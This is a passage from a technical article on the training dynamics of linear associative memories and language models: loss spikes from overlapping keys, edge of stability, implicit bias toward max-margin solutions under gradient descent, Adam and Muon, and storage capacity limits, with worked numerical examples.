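| 100 | 26.1 | 11 | 0.0004 |

Work on logistic regression explains this. With two answers, only the vector (u_1 − u_2)^T W affects the margins, so training the matrix is the same as logistic regression, the standard method for separating two classes with a linear model. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues proved in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss* (2024) that, on separable data and for large η, the unstable phase ends within a number of steps proportional to η. After t further steps, the loss is about 1/(ηt), up to logarithmic factors.

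This makes instability useful. With a budget of T steps and a learning rate proportional to T, the final loss is roughly 1/T². Wu and colleagues also construct a dataset of two examples on which, if the learning rate is constant and the loss never rises, the final loss is at least of order 1/T. On such data, training with a constant learning rate has to pass through a spike to get the faster rate. But *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) proves that a simple increasing learning rate schedule makes the loss fall exponentially without any unstable phase.

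For two tokens, the bound proportional to η turned out to be far too pessimistic. Crawshaw and Liu (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent*, showed that for two-dimensional data the length of the unstable phase has a limit that doesn't depend on η at all, once η is large enough. Two keys span only two dimensions, so this covers the two-token model. Their argument follows the path of the weights:

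1. The loss is low in a region around the direction that separates the data with the largest margin, and this region gets wider further out.
2. Each gradient step points towards that region, so training can stay out of it only by jumping across from one side to the other.
3. The further out the weights are, the longer the jump has to be, and a long jump also carries them further out. Each one multiplies their progress by at least a fixed factor greater than 1.
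4. Progress therefore grows exponentially with the number of jumps, and the weights soon reach a place where the region is too wide to jump over.

Wen, Wen and Teng (2026), in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression*, proved that the same does not hold in every number of dimensions, although experiments had suggested it might. For n examples in d dimensions, the unstable phase can last on the order of (log η)^k steps in the worst case, where k is the smaller of n − 2 and d − 2. With three or more examples, one whose gradient has become negligible can repeatedly regain its influence as the others keep moving the weights. The loss may keep oscillating even after the model classifies every example correctly.

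The growth is still slow. Raising η from 10 to 10,000 multiplies log η by four, so it would lengthen the worst case for three examples about fourfold, whereas the older bound allowed a thousandfold increase. Gong and Li (2026), in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, reached a similar bound by a different method. They also note that no margin falls if all the examples have non-negative inner products with each other after the sign of one class is flipped. In the two-token model, this condition is α ≤ 0.

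These results weaken one side of the trade-off because, for separable data with two answers, a larger learning rate can lengthen the unstable phase only slightly, though it makes the spikes much higher. The results assume full batches and fixed keys, and they don't cover inconsistent answers, for which too large a learning rate prevents convergence.

### Five tokens and a small transformer

Cabannes and colleagues also simulated five tokens, each with its own answer and with frequencies proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. They drew the embeddings at random from a sphere in 3, 5 or 10 dimensions and tracked every token's margin for just over 20 steps. In each dimension they used a learning rate of 3 and a larger one, which was 10 in three dimensions and 20 in the others.

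The margins of common tokens rose faster, as they do with orthogonal keys. The larger learning rate sped up learning but made the margins oscillate, most of all in low dimensions, where random vectors overlap more (typically about 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.32 in ten). In three dimensions the matrix couldn't store all five associations and favoured the most frequent ones, so those runs reflect both interference and a lack of capacity.

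Their last experiment used a two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers. The training data were 16,384 sequences of 256 tokens, from a vocabulary of 64. Within a sequence, each trigger token was always followed by the same output token, which was redrawn for every sequence. The model therefore had to find an earlier occurrence of the trigger and copy the token after it, as an induction head does. They computed the loss only on output tokens that the model could infer from the context, and used the full dataset at every step.

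The first set of runs trained only the second layer's output matrix, with learning rates from 20 to 200. This problem is convex, like the one-matrix model, and the results looked similar. Higher rates reduced the loss faster, with some spikes and some oscillation in the margins. The second set trained the three matrices that the task requires, with learning rates from 2 to 20. Spikes became more frequent at high rates, but those runs also ended with much lower losses. The output matrix's margins oscillated more at first and later rose together. A model with 128 dimensions learned faster than one with 64.

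The pattern agrees with the theory, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Cabannes and colleagues attribute the spikes in the first set to overlapping embeddings, but they didn't vary the overlap separately from the dimension. The output tokens were also equally common, while the two-token spike requires unequal frequencies. Attention may be another source of overlap, because early in training it averages over the whole sequence, which gives the inputs to the output matrix a large common component. When all three matrices train together, each one also changes the inputs or gradients of the others, and Cabannes and colleagues suggest that this causes the stronger oscillations.

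### Opposing signals in deep networks

Similar oscillations occur in much larger networks. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, trained an 18-layer image classifier with full-batch gradient descent and looked for the images whose loss changed most from one step to the next. They found pairs of small groups that share a strong feature but have different labels. One pair consisted of planes against a blue sky and other objects against a blue sky. A step that strengthens the link from sky to "plane" lowers the first group's loss and raises the second's, and the next step does the reverse. The two groups' losses alternately rose and fell by growing amounts until the overall loss spiked.

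They found the same alternation in loss in a transformer trained on text, for example between passages where a colon is followed by "the" and passages where it is followed by a line break. They sorted the examples into groups by eye, so the evidence for each feature is informal, but the alternating losses can be measured directly.

Blue sky plays the same role as the shared part of two overlapping keys. Both are large and push the model towards one answer for everything, while a smaller difference separates the two groups. In the one-matrix model, the sharpness is highest at the start and falls as the margins grow, so spikes come early. In deep networks, the sharpness instead tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η and then stays close to that value, while the loss goes up and down but falls over longer periods. This behavior is known as the edge of stability.

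Rosenfeld and Risteski attribute the rise in sharpness to depth. As the layers amplify useful features, a small change in how the network uses a feature such as sky has a larger effect on its output. They prove that the sharpness of a two-layer linear network can fall and then rise. A single matrix with fixed embeddings has no other layer to amplify its inputs, so it can reproduce the alternation between groups but not the late return of instability.

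Oscillation may also affect what a network learns. Rosenfeld and Risteski found that a network's response to a sky-coloured image gradually weakened while its predictions oscillated, whereas such responses kept growing with a very small learning rate. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) tested the effect in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*. They split training runs in two when they reached the edge of stability. One branch kept its learning rate, and the other halved it, which temporarily made training stable again.

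With a squared-error loss, the branch at the edge of stability learned unusual and mislabelled images faster, but learned typical images and those near the class boundary more slowly. With cross-entropy, it learned only the mislabelled images faster, because the gradients of unusual but correctly labelled images had saturated. The effect weakened as the number of classes grew, so it may be small for a language model with tens of thousands of possible next tokens.

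### Momentum, normalisation and adaptive optimizers

The two-token model uses plain gradient descent on a single matrix, while language models use momentum, normalisation layers and adaptive optimizers, all of which change the point at which training becomes unstable.

Adam divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so stability depends on the sharpness after this rescaling. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives the threshold for the rescaled sharpness as (2/η)(1 + β_1)/(1 − β_1), where β_1 is the momentum decay factor. For β_1 = 0.9 this is 38/η, which can't be compared directly with the 0.49 of the worked example because of the rescaling. The particle system also no longer holds under Adam, because Adam's steps depend on the coordinates of the embeddings and the overlaps alone don't determine how the scores change.

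The rescaling can also cause spikes. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) followed seven spikes in a small transformer. Before each one, Adam's running average of squared gradients shrank, which made the effective steps larger, until the rescaled curvature exceeded the threshold. Saturation could cause such a decline. Making the average respond faster reduced the number of spikes, including in a language model with 187 million parameters.

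Rosenfeld and Risteski conjecture that batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics from the current batch, reduces the influence of opposing signals, but they didn't test this directly.

Large models train close to instability much of the time. Cai, Huang and colleagues extended the definition of the edge of stability to random batches and adaptive optimizers, and tested language models with up to 787 million parameters (*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, 2026). Most checkpoints were at this edge, but those trained with a sufficiently small learning rate or batch size were not.

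Spikes also continue late into training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of language models, found that only 52% of the spikes in its 32-billion-parameter model fell in the first 40% of training. Frequent tokens overpowering rare ones at the start can't explain the other 48%, unless something raises the sharpness again or changes the data.

Some of these spikes have causes outside the model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the OLMo 2 language models, linked many spikes to text containing long repeated sequences. Leaving these sequences out of the loss removed many of the spikes but not all, and the same sequence could cause a spike in one run and not in another. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) reports that when an earlier team replayed the batches around its spikes from different checkpoints, the spikes didn't recur. It also reviews evidence that rounding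 errors in the softmax gradient can destabilise training. A spike in a large model is therefore weak evidence of interference between associations unless the losses on the affected examples also move in opposite directions.

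## The matrix that training approaches in the long run

If one matrix recalls every pair, infinitely many others do too. For example, doubling the France term in the orthonormal store of three capitals changes none of its answers, and neither does adding a small random matrix. Scaling up any of these matrices brings its loss arbitrarily close to zero, so a low loss doesn't determine which one training will produce. That depends on the training method, whose tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well is called its implicit bias.

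Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that under gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, the matrix grows without bound, but its direction (the matrix divided by its norm) converges to the max-margin solution. The norm here is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

### Why the norm diverges while the direction settles

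Suppose that V is a matrix that recalls every pair. Adding a little of V to W raises all of W's margins and so lowers the loss. The slope of the loss in the direction of V is

−Σ_x p(x) Σ_y p_W(y | x) × (margin of V over y on input x)

where the inner sum runs over the wrong answers. Every margin of V is positive, and the softmax never gives a wrong answer a probability of exactly zero, so this slope is negative at every finite W. The gradient therefore can't be zero at any finite matrix. But gradient descent with a small enough learning rate does drive the gradient towards zero. That can only happen if the probability of every wrong answer approaches zero, which requires infinite margins and an infinite norm.

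The direction settles because the writes become more and more unequal. Late in training, a pair with margin m receives a write of strength about e^(−m). If W grows in a fixed direction, the margins of any two pairs stay in the same ratio, say 2 to 3. The first pair's write is about 7 times as strong as the second's when the margins are 4 and 6, and about 22,000 times as strong when they are 20 and 30. Eventually only the pairs with the smallest margin, known as support vectors, add anything noticeable to the matrix. W can then keep growing in the same direction only if the writes of those pairs add up to a matrix in that direction, which is the mathematical condition for the max-margin solution.

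Soudry and colleagues prove that for almost every separable dataset

W_t = Ŵ log t + a bounded remainder

where Ŵ is the matrix of smallest norm whose margins are all at least 1. The starting matrix and the learning rate affect only the remainder, provided that the learning rate is small enough.

### Equal weights for orthogonal keys

For orthonormal keys and values, Ŵ has a simple form. The third theorem of Cabannes and colleagues gives the limit under gradient flow:

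W_t / log t → Σ_x (u_correct − ū) e_x^T

Here ū is the plain average of all M values. The frequency p(x) doesn't appear, so every association ends up with the same weight. After one step from an empty matrix, the common pair, with frequency 0.6, was twelve times as strong as the rare pair, with frequency 0.05, but in the limit the two are equally strong.

The result follows from the margin formula for many answers, (M − 1)m + e^m = 1 + M p(x) t. Late in training, the exponential dominates the left-hand side, and

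m ≈ log t + log(M p(x))

The first term is the same for every pair, and the second is a constant offset that depends on frequency. Dividing by log t leaves 1 plus a term that shrinks to zero. Cabannes and colleagues state the limit up to a constant factor, and this calculation shows that the factor is 1. A geometric error in their appendix gives a different value for the factor but doesn't affect the theorem.

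When the keys are orthogonal, the max-margin solution gives every pair equal weight. When keys overlap, it still equalises the margins of the support vectors, but this may require unequal weights. In the limit, a pair's weight depends on how hard the pair is to separate from the others. In an example with three inputs and two possible answers, inputs 1 and 2 have different answers and a key overlap of 0.5, and input 3's key is orthogonal to both. The max-margin solution stores the first two pairs twice as strongly as the third, however common each one is.

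### Two overlapping keys

The fourth theorem of Cabannes and colleagues relates the growing sum and bounded difference of two competing margins to the matrix W. Under gradient flow from W = 0, the average of the two margins, ½(u_1 − u_2)^T W (e_1 − e_2), grows logarithmically, while half their difference, ½(u_1 − u_2)^T W (e_1 + e_2), approaches ½ log(p_1/p_2). So W grows along e_1 − e_2, the part of the keys that differs between the tokens, and stays bounded along e_1 + e_2, the part they share.

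At the balance point, where the two writes are equally strong, large margins satisfy p_1 e^(−m_1) = p_2 e^(−m_2), so m_1 − m_2 = log(p_1/p_2). With frequencies of 0.75 and 0.25, the common token's margin ends up 1.10 above the rare one's. Cabannes and colleagues state that the bounded part settles at a rate of 1/t. Linearising the equations around the balance point shows that this rate does not hold for negative overlaps α, where an initial deviation shrinks as t^(−(1+α)/(1−α)), which is only t^(−1/3) at α = −0.5.

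Overlap between the keys also lowers the margins by an amount that stays nearly constant late in training. With unit keys and orthonormal values, the average margin at that stage is close to log(2(1 − α)√(p_1 p_2) t). Compared with orthogonal keys, an overlap of 0.95 therefore lowers both margins by log 20, or about 3, and any given large margin takes 20 times as long to reach. Overlap also makes the limit less robust, because a matrix of norm 1 can give both tokens a margin of at most √(1 − α), which is 1 for orthogonal keys but only 0.22 at an overlap of 0.95.

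Neither constant affects the final direction, because the growing term eventually becomes much larger than both. At any finite time, however, both remain in the matrix. When the average margin is 5, the frequency term for the 0.75 and 0.25 tokens is still 11% as large as the growing term.

### How long equal weighting takes

The claim that frequency stops mattering in the long run rests on four premises:

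1. Some matrix recalls every pair, and each input has only one correct answer.
2. The embeddings stay fixed.
3. Nothing pulls the weights back towards zero.
4. Training lasts long enough for log t to dwarf the constant offsets.

The fourth condition is the hardest to satisfy. For example, if two pairs have orthogonal keys, two possible answers and frequencies of 0.1 and 0.0001, the rarer pair's margin is eventually smaller than the other's by log 1,000, or about 6.9.

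| Time | Margin at frequency 0.1 | Margin at frequency 0.0001 | Rare margin as a share of the frequent one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 7.60 | 0.79 | 10% |
| 10^6 | 12.21 | 5.28 | 43% |
| 10^9 | 19.11 | 12.21 | 64% |
| 10^12 | 26.02 | 19.11 | 73% |
| 10^30 | 67.47 | 60.56 | 90% |

No training run will last 10^30 time units, and rounding in 32-bit arithmetic would interfere much earlier, at a margin of about 16, when the rare pair would be at 57% of the frequent one. The table agrees with the general rates that Soudry and colleagues prove. The loss falls as 1/t, but the error in the direction falls only as 1/log t.

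A very large learning rate lowers the loss faster but can make the weights less equal. Gong and Li show that, for separable data with two answers, a learning rate of 1/ε brings the loss down to ε in a number of steps that grows only as a power of log(1/ε). Their result doesn't describe the direction of the weight matrix. With η = 1,000, the first step gives the two pairs in the table margins of 100 and 0.1. The frequent pair is then so saturated that its margin hardly changes, and the rare one would need nearly 10^40 steps to reach a margin of 90. Cabannes and colleagues write that large learning rates help rare pairs catch up, but this holds only as long as the first few steps don't overshoot so far.

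Rescaling every gradient to a fixed length makes convergence much faster, because saturation then no longer slows the growth of the matrix. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) lists the known rates at which the smallest margin, relative to the norm, approaches its maximum. After t steps, the remaining gap shrinks as 1/log t for gradient descent, as 1/t with rescaled gradients, and as (log t)/t² for accelerated methods. For two orthogonal pairs, one a thousand times as frequent as the other, rescaled steps of length 0.1 would bring the rare pair to 90% of the frequent pair's margin in about 700 steps.

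### Importance weights and weight decay

Engineers sometimes multiply the loss on rare examples by an importance weight to try to improve how well the model learns them. In the one-matrix model, multiplying a pair's loss by w has the same effect as multiplying its frequency by w. Late in training, this weighting adds another constant offset, log w, to the pair's margin, so its influence on the matrix's direction should fade.

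Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that importance weighting had a significant effect early in the training of standard neural networks, across several tasks and architectures. After enough passes through the data, however, they couldn't distinguish the results of most weight ratios between 256:1 and 1:256 from those of unweighted training. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a formal account of this fading based on the implicit bias of gradient descent.

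Byrd and Lipton also found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights and which gradient descent applies as weight decay, restored some of the effect of importance weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. The one-matrix model suggests why L2 regularisation matters. Adding (λ/2)|W|² to the loss stops each margin at a finite value. With two answers, unit keys and orthonormal values, that value satisfies

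m (1 + e^m) = 2p(x)/λ

For λ = 0.0001, the margin stops at 5.83 for the pair with frequency 0.1 and at 0.67 for the pair with frequency 0.0001. The rare pair's margin stays at 12% of the frequent pair's however long training continues. Smaller values of λ bring the solution closer to equal weights, but again only logarithmically.

Frequency and importance weighting therefore still affect the learned weights in any run that uses weight decay or stops early. Language models are usually trained with both, so the max-margin solution better describes the direction in which their weights drift than their final weights.

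### Contexts with several valid answers

Most contexts in natural text have more than one possible continuation, which violates the first premise. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) extends the theory to this case. The model is still a single matrix with fixed context embeddings, but each context can be followed by several tokens in the training data, with different frequencies.

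If the data allow the loss to approach its lower bound, the matrix splits into two parts that behave differently:

- One part determines the score differences between tokens that do follow a context. It converges to a finite matrix that reproduces the logarithms of their frequency ratios.
- The other part separates those tokens from the ones that never follow the context. It grows without limit, and its direction maximises the margin between the two groups.

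Suppose "doctor" follows a context three times as often as "lawyer", and no other word follows it. The score of "doctor" settles log 3, or about 1.10, above that of "lawyer", while both scores rise without limit above those of all other words. The matrix therefore permanently reflects the relative frequencies of the two answers. In the long run, the frequency of the context affects neither the gap between the two scores nor their growth above the rest, just as it has no lasting effect when there is only one answer.

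The second group contains every word that never follows the context in the training data, including good continuations. In the limit, the model gives every word in the group a probability of zero, so in this respect the long-run solution is worse than one from earlier in training.

Thrampoulidis shows that the split is guaranteed when the embeddings have more dimensions than there are distinct contexts and the context embeddings are linearly independent. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. But a large corpus contains far more distinct contexts than any model has dimensions, so a single linear layer with fixed embeddings is unlikely to reach this limit on real text.

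### When the inputs also change

In a real network, the vectors entering a matrix change while the matrix trains. Soudry and colleagues point out that their theorem still applies to the last layer if its inputs eventually become fixed and separable. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, for 4,000 passes through the data. Between passes 50 and 4,000:

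- the norm of the last layer rose from 13.6 to 27.5
- the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003
- the error rate on unseen images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%
- the loss on unseen images rose from 0.52 to 1.18

The theory explains how the average loss on validation data can rise while the number of errors falls. As the norm grows, the network becomes more confident in all its answers, including the wrong ones, and the loss on a wrong answer grows about as fast as the norm. A rising validation loss is therefore a poor signal for when to stop training if the goal is accuracy. The measurements are consistent with a slowly growing last layer, but the norm and the losses aren't enough to tell whether its direction approached the max-margin solution.

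### Adam and Muon maximise different margins

The max-margin solution depends on how one measures the size of a matrix. Gradient descent favours a small Frobenius norm because it measures the length of its own steps that way. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, proved corresponding results for optimizers that measure their steps differently:

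| Method | Norm for which it maximises the smallest margin |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Frobenius norm |
| Sign descent, and Adam without its stability constant | Largest absolute entry |
| Spectral descent, which sets all nonzero singular values of the gradient to 1 | Largest singular value (the spectral norm) |

When the learning rate shrinks as 1/√t, the margin gap for sign descent and spectral descent on n examples falls as (log t + n)/√t. A later version, *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data*, extends the spectral result to Muon, which adds momentum to spectral descent.

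When the keys and values are orthonormal and each input has a different answer, the equally weighted matrix that gradient descent approaches also has the largest possible margin for the spectral norm, so the methods differ mainly in how fast they approach it.

Gradient descent and exact spectral descent can reach different solutions when the data are less symmetrical. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) uses a single example whose score is 2W_11 + W_22, where W_11 and W_22 are the diagonal entries of a 2-by-2 matrix. Among matrices that give a score of 1, the one with the smallest Frobenius norm has diagonal entries 0.4 and 0.2, and the one with the smallest spectral norm has 1/3 for both. Gradient descent weights the two entries in proportion to their coefficients in the score, while exact spectral descent weights them equally.

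In practice, Muon pushes the gradient's singular values towards 1 without computing them exactly. It divides the gradient by its norm plus a small constant, 10^(−7) by default, and then applies a polynomial five times. Late in training, the gradient becomes much smaller than this constant, so the division no longer scales it to a standard size. The polynomial is almost linear for such small inputs, which makes the update proportional to the gradient. Muon then behaves like gradient descent, and Wu and colleagues prove that it converges to the same Frobenius max-margin solution.

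Removing the constant doesn't restore the spectral solution. With five rounds of the polynomial, the ratio W_11/W_22 in the example lies between 0.56 and 0.75, whereas it is 1 for the spectral solution and 2 for the Frobenius solution. For a simpler, cubic polynomial, letting the number of rounds grow with the logarithm of the training step t does restore the spectral solution, with a margin gap that shrinks as 1/log t.

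Adam also has a stability constant, with a similar effect. In experiments by Fan and colleagues, Adam first moved towards the solution for the largest-entry norm and later shifted towards the one for the Frobenius norm. They think this shift would happen unrealistically late with the tiny constants used in practice.

The same probably applies to Muon. Gradients on random batches of text don't shrink to 10^(−7), because text is never fully predictable. The proof by Wu and colleagues also requires a small learning rate. For inputs of norm 1, two answers, no momentum, and Muon's default constant and polynomial, it covers only learning rates below about 10^(−9), far smaller than anyone uses.

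## When the matrix cannot hold every association

The max-margin solution exists only if some matrix recalls every pair. If one does, enough training will make a rare pair's negative margin positive. If none does, some pairs stay wrong however long training lasts. The two cases look the same at a single checkpoint. In the example from Kim and colleagues with d = 10,000, the matrix recalls about 20 pairs after one gradient step but can store a few million, so with enough training it will also recall the next few million most frequent pairs.

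*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* gives a way to prove that no matrix W can store every pair. Each margin is linear in W, and for input x and wrong answer y its coefficients are the entries of (u_correct − u_y) e_x^T. If a weighted sum of these matrices is zero, with non-negative weights that are not all zero, then the same weighted sum of the margins is zero for every W, so the margins can't all be positive.

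Training can produce such weights. The loss gradient is the negative of a sum of the same matrices, each weighted by p(x) p_W(y | x). If the gradient is exactly zero at some finite matrix, these weights prove that no matrix recalls every pair.

### How many pairs fit

If the keys are linearly independent, a matrix can map each one to any output, so it can store every pair. Orthogonal keys are a special case, and at most d keys can be orthogonal in d dimensions. With more than d keys, some are combinations of others, and their outputs must be the same combinations of the others' outputs. Whether this causes errors depends on the keys' directions and the answers assigned to them. If three random keys in the plane are each randomly assigned one of two answers, a matrix can recall all three in 75% of cases.

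Suppose the keys and values are random vectors of length one in d dimensions, and W is the plain sum of u_correct e_x^T over N pairs. The correct answer then scores about 1. Each other pair adds the product of a key overlap and a value overlap to a wrong answer's score. If all the answers are distinct, both overlaps are about 1/√d, so each pair contributes about 1/d. The contributions have random signs, so N of them add up to about √N/d. This rough estimate stays below 1 as long as N is below d².

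If K inputs share an answer, their value overlap with that answer is 1 instead of 1/√d. Together they add about √(K/d) to its score, so K has to stay below about d. With only two answers, the limit on N is therefore of order d, even though W has d² entries. Even the best matrix has a limit of order d, because only the d numbers in (u_1 − u_2)^T W affect the margins. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that d such numbers can separate about 2d random keys with random labels.

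More generally, if the number of possible answers, M, is smaller than d, the matrix has about M × d useful numbers. A matrix with d = 1,000 that maps cities to 200 countries has about 200,000 useful numbers, whereas one that maps thousands of cities to their mayors can use all one million.

Two results on capacity differ because they assume different numbers of answers. In *Learning Associative Memories with Gradient Descent*, Cabannes and colleagues write that the best matrix can usually store about d associations, citing their earlier paper on scaling laws. Nichani and colleagues prove a capacity of order d², up to logarithmic factors. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* points out that the two papers by Cabannes and colleagues keep the number of answers fixed as d grows, while Nichani and colleagues give every input its own answer. Nichani and colleagues say that without this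 assumption the capacity may be as low as d.

Their first theorem assumes all embeddings are drawn at random from the unit sphere. If d² is at least N times a power of log N, the plain sum of outer products recalls every pair with high probability. The proof shows that each margin has mean 1 and variance about 2/d + 2N/d², then bounds the chance that any margin is negative.

### Measuring the capacity

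Nichani and colleagues also measured the capacity of trained matrices. For each dimension d, they trained with cross-entropy on datasets of different sizes, in which every input had a different answer, and recorded the largest N at which accuracy reached 99%. The d² required for N associations grew in proportion to N log N.

A matrix that passes this test can still get one pair in a hundred wrong. When a dataset fails the test, longer training might have stored the missing pairs. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the scaling than for the exact limit.

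*Sharp Capacity Thresholds* finds the exact limit for large random problems with distinct answers:

d² = 2N log N

The noise in each wrong answer's score is about √N/d, and the largest of N such random scores is about √(2 log N) times bigger. Setting this largest score equal to the correct score of 1 gives the threshold d² = 2N log N. If d² is above this threshold by any fixed percentage, some matrix almost certainly recalls every pair, and if it is below by any fixed percentage, almost certainly none does.

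The plain sum of outer products needs d² to be about 8N log N, because its correct scores also fluctuate and a few fall too low. The proof raises these few by reserving a small share of the coordinates for extra copies of the weak pairs. According to *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, solutions close to capacity do something similar for every pair, raising each correct score just above its strongest competitor, with little variation.

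For d = 1,000, the formulas give about 13,000 pairs for the plain sum and 46,000 for the best matrix. Matrices of practical size can hold more than the second formula predicts, because capacity approaches the predicted value very slowly as d grows. A conjectured correction, d² = N(2 log N − 3 log log N), would raise the estimate to about 67,000. In simulations, the fitted coefficient of log log N was −2.97, close to the conjectured −3.

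### Cross-entropy can give up the wrong pair

When the pairs don't all fit, the matrix with the lowest cross-entropy may make more errors than necessary, even though a low enough cross-entropy guarantees full recall when every pair fits.

A case with two dimensions, two answers and three inputs is small enough to check by hand:

| Input | Frequency | Key | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | (1, 0) | 1 |
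| 2 | 0.3 | (0.8, 0.6) | 2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | (0.8, −0.6) | 2 |

All three keys have length one, and the first lies midway between the other two. Adding the second and third gives (1.6, 0), which is 1.6 times the first. Since inputs 2 and 3 need the opposite answer to input 1, their margins have the opposite sign, and every matrix satisfies

1.6 m_1 + m_2 + m_3 = 0

The three margins can't all be positive, but any two can. Keeping input 1 and one of the others gives the fewest errors, with an accuracy of 70%.

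To find the minimum of the cross-entropy, write w for (u_1 − u_2)^T W. Inputs 2 and 3 are mirror images with equal frequencies, so at the minimum w has the form (−r, 0), and the margins are −r, 0.8r and 0.8r. Setting the gradient to zero gives

0.4 / (1 + e^(−r)) = 0.48 / (1 + e^(0.8r))

The solution is r ≈ 0.205, where both sides are about 0.220. The table compares this minimum with a matrix that makes fewer errors.

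| w | m_1 | m_2 | m_3 | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.205, 0), the minimum | −0.205 | 0.164 | 0.164 | 0.689 | 60% |
| (1, −2) | 1 | 0.4 | −2 | 0.917 | 70% |
| (0.1, −0.2) | 0.1 | 0.04 | −0.2 | 0.699 | 70% |

The matrix that minimizes the loss does not recall the most frequent pair. Scaling down the better matrix lowers its loss, but not to the minimum. No matrix that recalls input 1 can have a loss below 0.693, the loss at W = 0. The loss is convex, so it never falls below its tangent plane at W = 0, which here is 0.693 + 0.04 m_1, and m_1 is positive whenever the matrix recalls input 1.

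Unlike the error count, which depends only on the sign of each margin, cross-entropy also depends on its size. Raising both of the rarer margins by 1 lowers the frequent one by 1.25. Near W = 0, equal increases in any margin reduce the loss by the same amount per example, so we can compare the changes by weighting them by frequency. The rarer margins add 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 to the weighted total, and the frequent one subtracts 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5.

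Raising the frequency of input 1 doesn't solve the problem. If that frequency is above 4/9 and the other two inputs are equally frequent, the matrix at the minimum recalls input 1 but neither of the others. With frequencies of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, its accuracy is 50%, although another matrix would reach 75%.

Cabannes and colleagues found similar cases by plotting the loss for d = M = 2. In their example with three inputs, the minimum of the cross-entropy had an error rate 27 percentage points above the lowest possible. With 30 inputs, the gap was 22 points. They report that three inputs are enough for the most frequent association to be lost, and that such mismatches become typical when N is much larger than d. Their runs with five tokens in three dimensions showed that the most frequent association isn't always the one lost.

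### Pairs that training learns and then loses

Cabannes and colleagues also show a run of stochastic gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.1 and about 1,000 steps, in which the model learns frequent pairs first and later forgets some of them. At first the frequent tokens dominate the gradient, and the matrix stores their associations well. Rare tokens then begin to influence the weights, and the final matrix makes more errors than necessary.

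Saturation explains how rare pairs gain this influence. With two answers, a pair's write has strength p(x)/(1 + e^m), where p(x) is the pair's frequency and m is its margin. A pair with frequency 0.3 and a margin of 3 has a write of strength 0.014, while a pair with frequency 0.02 and a margin of −3 has a write of strength 0.019. The second pair now influences the weights more, despite being fifteen times rarer. The correction could leave both margins positive if the matrix had room for both pairs, but without enough room, lowering the loss on rare pairs can permanently push a frequent pair's margin below zero.

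This differs from the loss of old facts in fine-tuning because the data distribution stays the same throughout. It also differs from the oscillation that a large learning rate can cause around a finite minimum, because here the answer is wrong even at the minimum.

More steps can't fix the error, because they bring the matrix closer to that minimum. In the three-input case, the loss has only one minimum in w. Small gradient steps that start at w = (1, −2), where accuracy is 70%, would end at (−0.205, 0), where it is 60%. Stopping early might preserve the better answers, but the training loss wouldn't be a guide to when to stop, because it keeps falling while the errors increase.

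### Dimension, loss and nonlinearity

A larger embedding dimension d lets the matrix store more pairs. Doubling d roughly quadruples the capacity if all answers are distinct, but only doubles it if all inputs share a few answers. In the example, three linearly independent keys in three dimensions would remove the conflict.

Changing the loss can change which pairs the matrix recalls, but it can't make all three fit in two dimensions. Reducing the weight on input 3 from 0.3 to 0.2 gives margins of about 0.05, 0.38 and −0.45 at the minimum, so the matrix recalls inputs 1 and 2. Importance weights therefore have a lasting effect here, whereas their influence on the direction of W fades when every pair fits. It is hard to know which pairs to give up. Minimizing the error count directly would decide this, but the count is flat almost everywhere, so gradient descent has no direction to follow.

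Another option is to require only that the correct answer rank near the top. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds* trains the matrix to score each correct answer above the average of its k strongest competitors, which guarantees it a place among the top k. If k is a fixed share of all answers, the logarithm disappears from the capacity. For a share of 10%, the formula gives about 0.25d² pairs, or roughly 250,000 for d = 1,000, and the fraction of exceptions approaches zero as d grows. The top 10% would then contain about 25,000 candidates, so this is useful only if later layers can narrow them down.

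A nonlinear layer can separate keys that a single matrix can't. Nichani and colleagues prove that a feed-forward layer with m hidden units can store on the order of m × d pairs, up to logarithmic factors. Their construction approximates a memory that raises each overlap between keys to a power k, which makes moderate overlaps small.

In the three-input example, the overlap of 0.8 between input 1 and each of the others falls to 0.41 when k = 4. If the memory stores the three pairs with equal weight, input 1's correct answer scores 1 and the wrong one scores 0.82. For inputs 2 and 3, the correct answer scores about 0.60 higher than the wrong one. The memory therefore recalls all three pairs in the same two dimensions.

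Sharing answers between inputs no longer reduces the capacity to order d. When Nichani and colleagues trained such layers on inputs that shared 32 answers, the number of stored pairs grew in proportion to m × d. The number of bits in the weights still limits how much they can store. If each of N inputs has an answer drawn at random from M options, perfect recall needs about N log₂ M bits, whatever the architecture or loss. A million inputs with 1,024 possible answers would need about 10 million bits.

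## Matrices trained as products, and growth in rank

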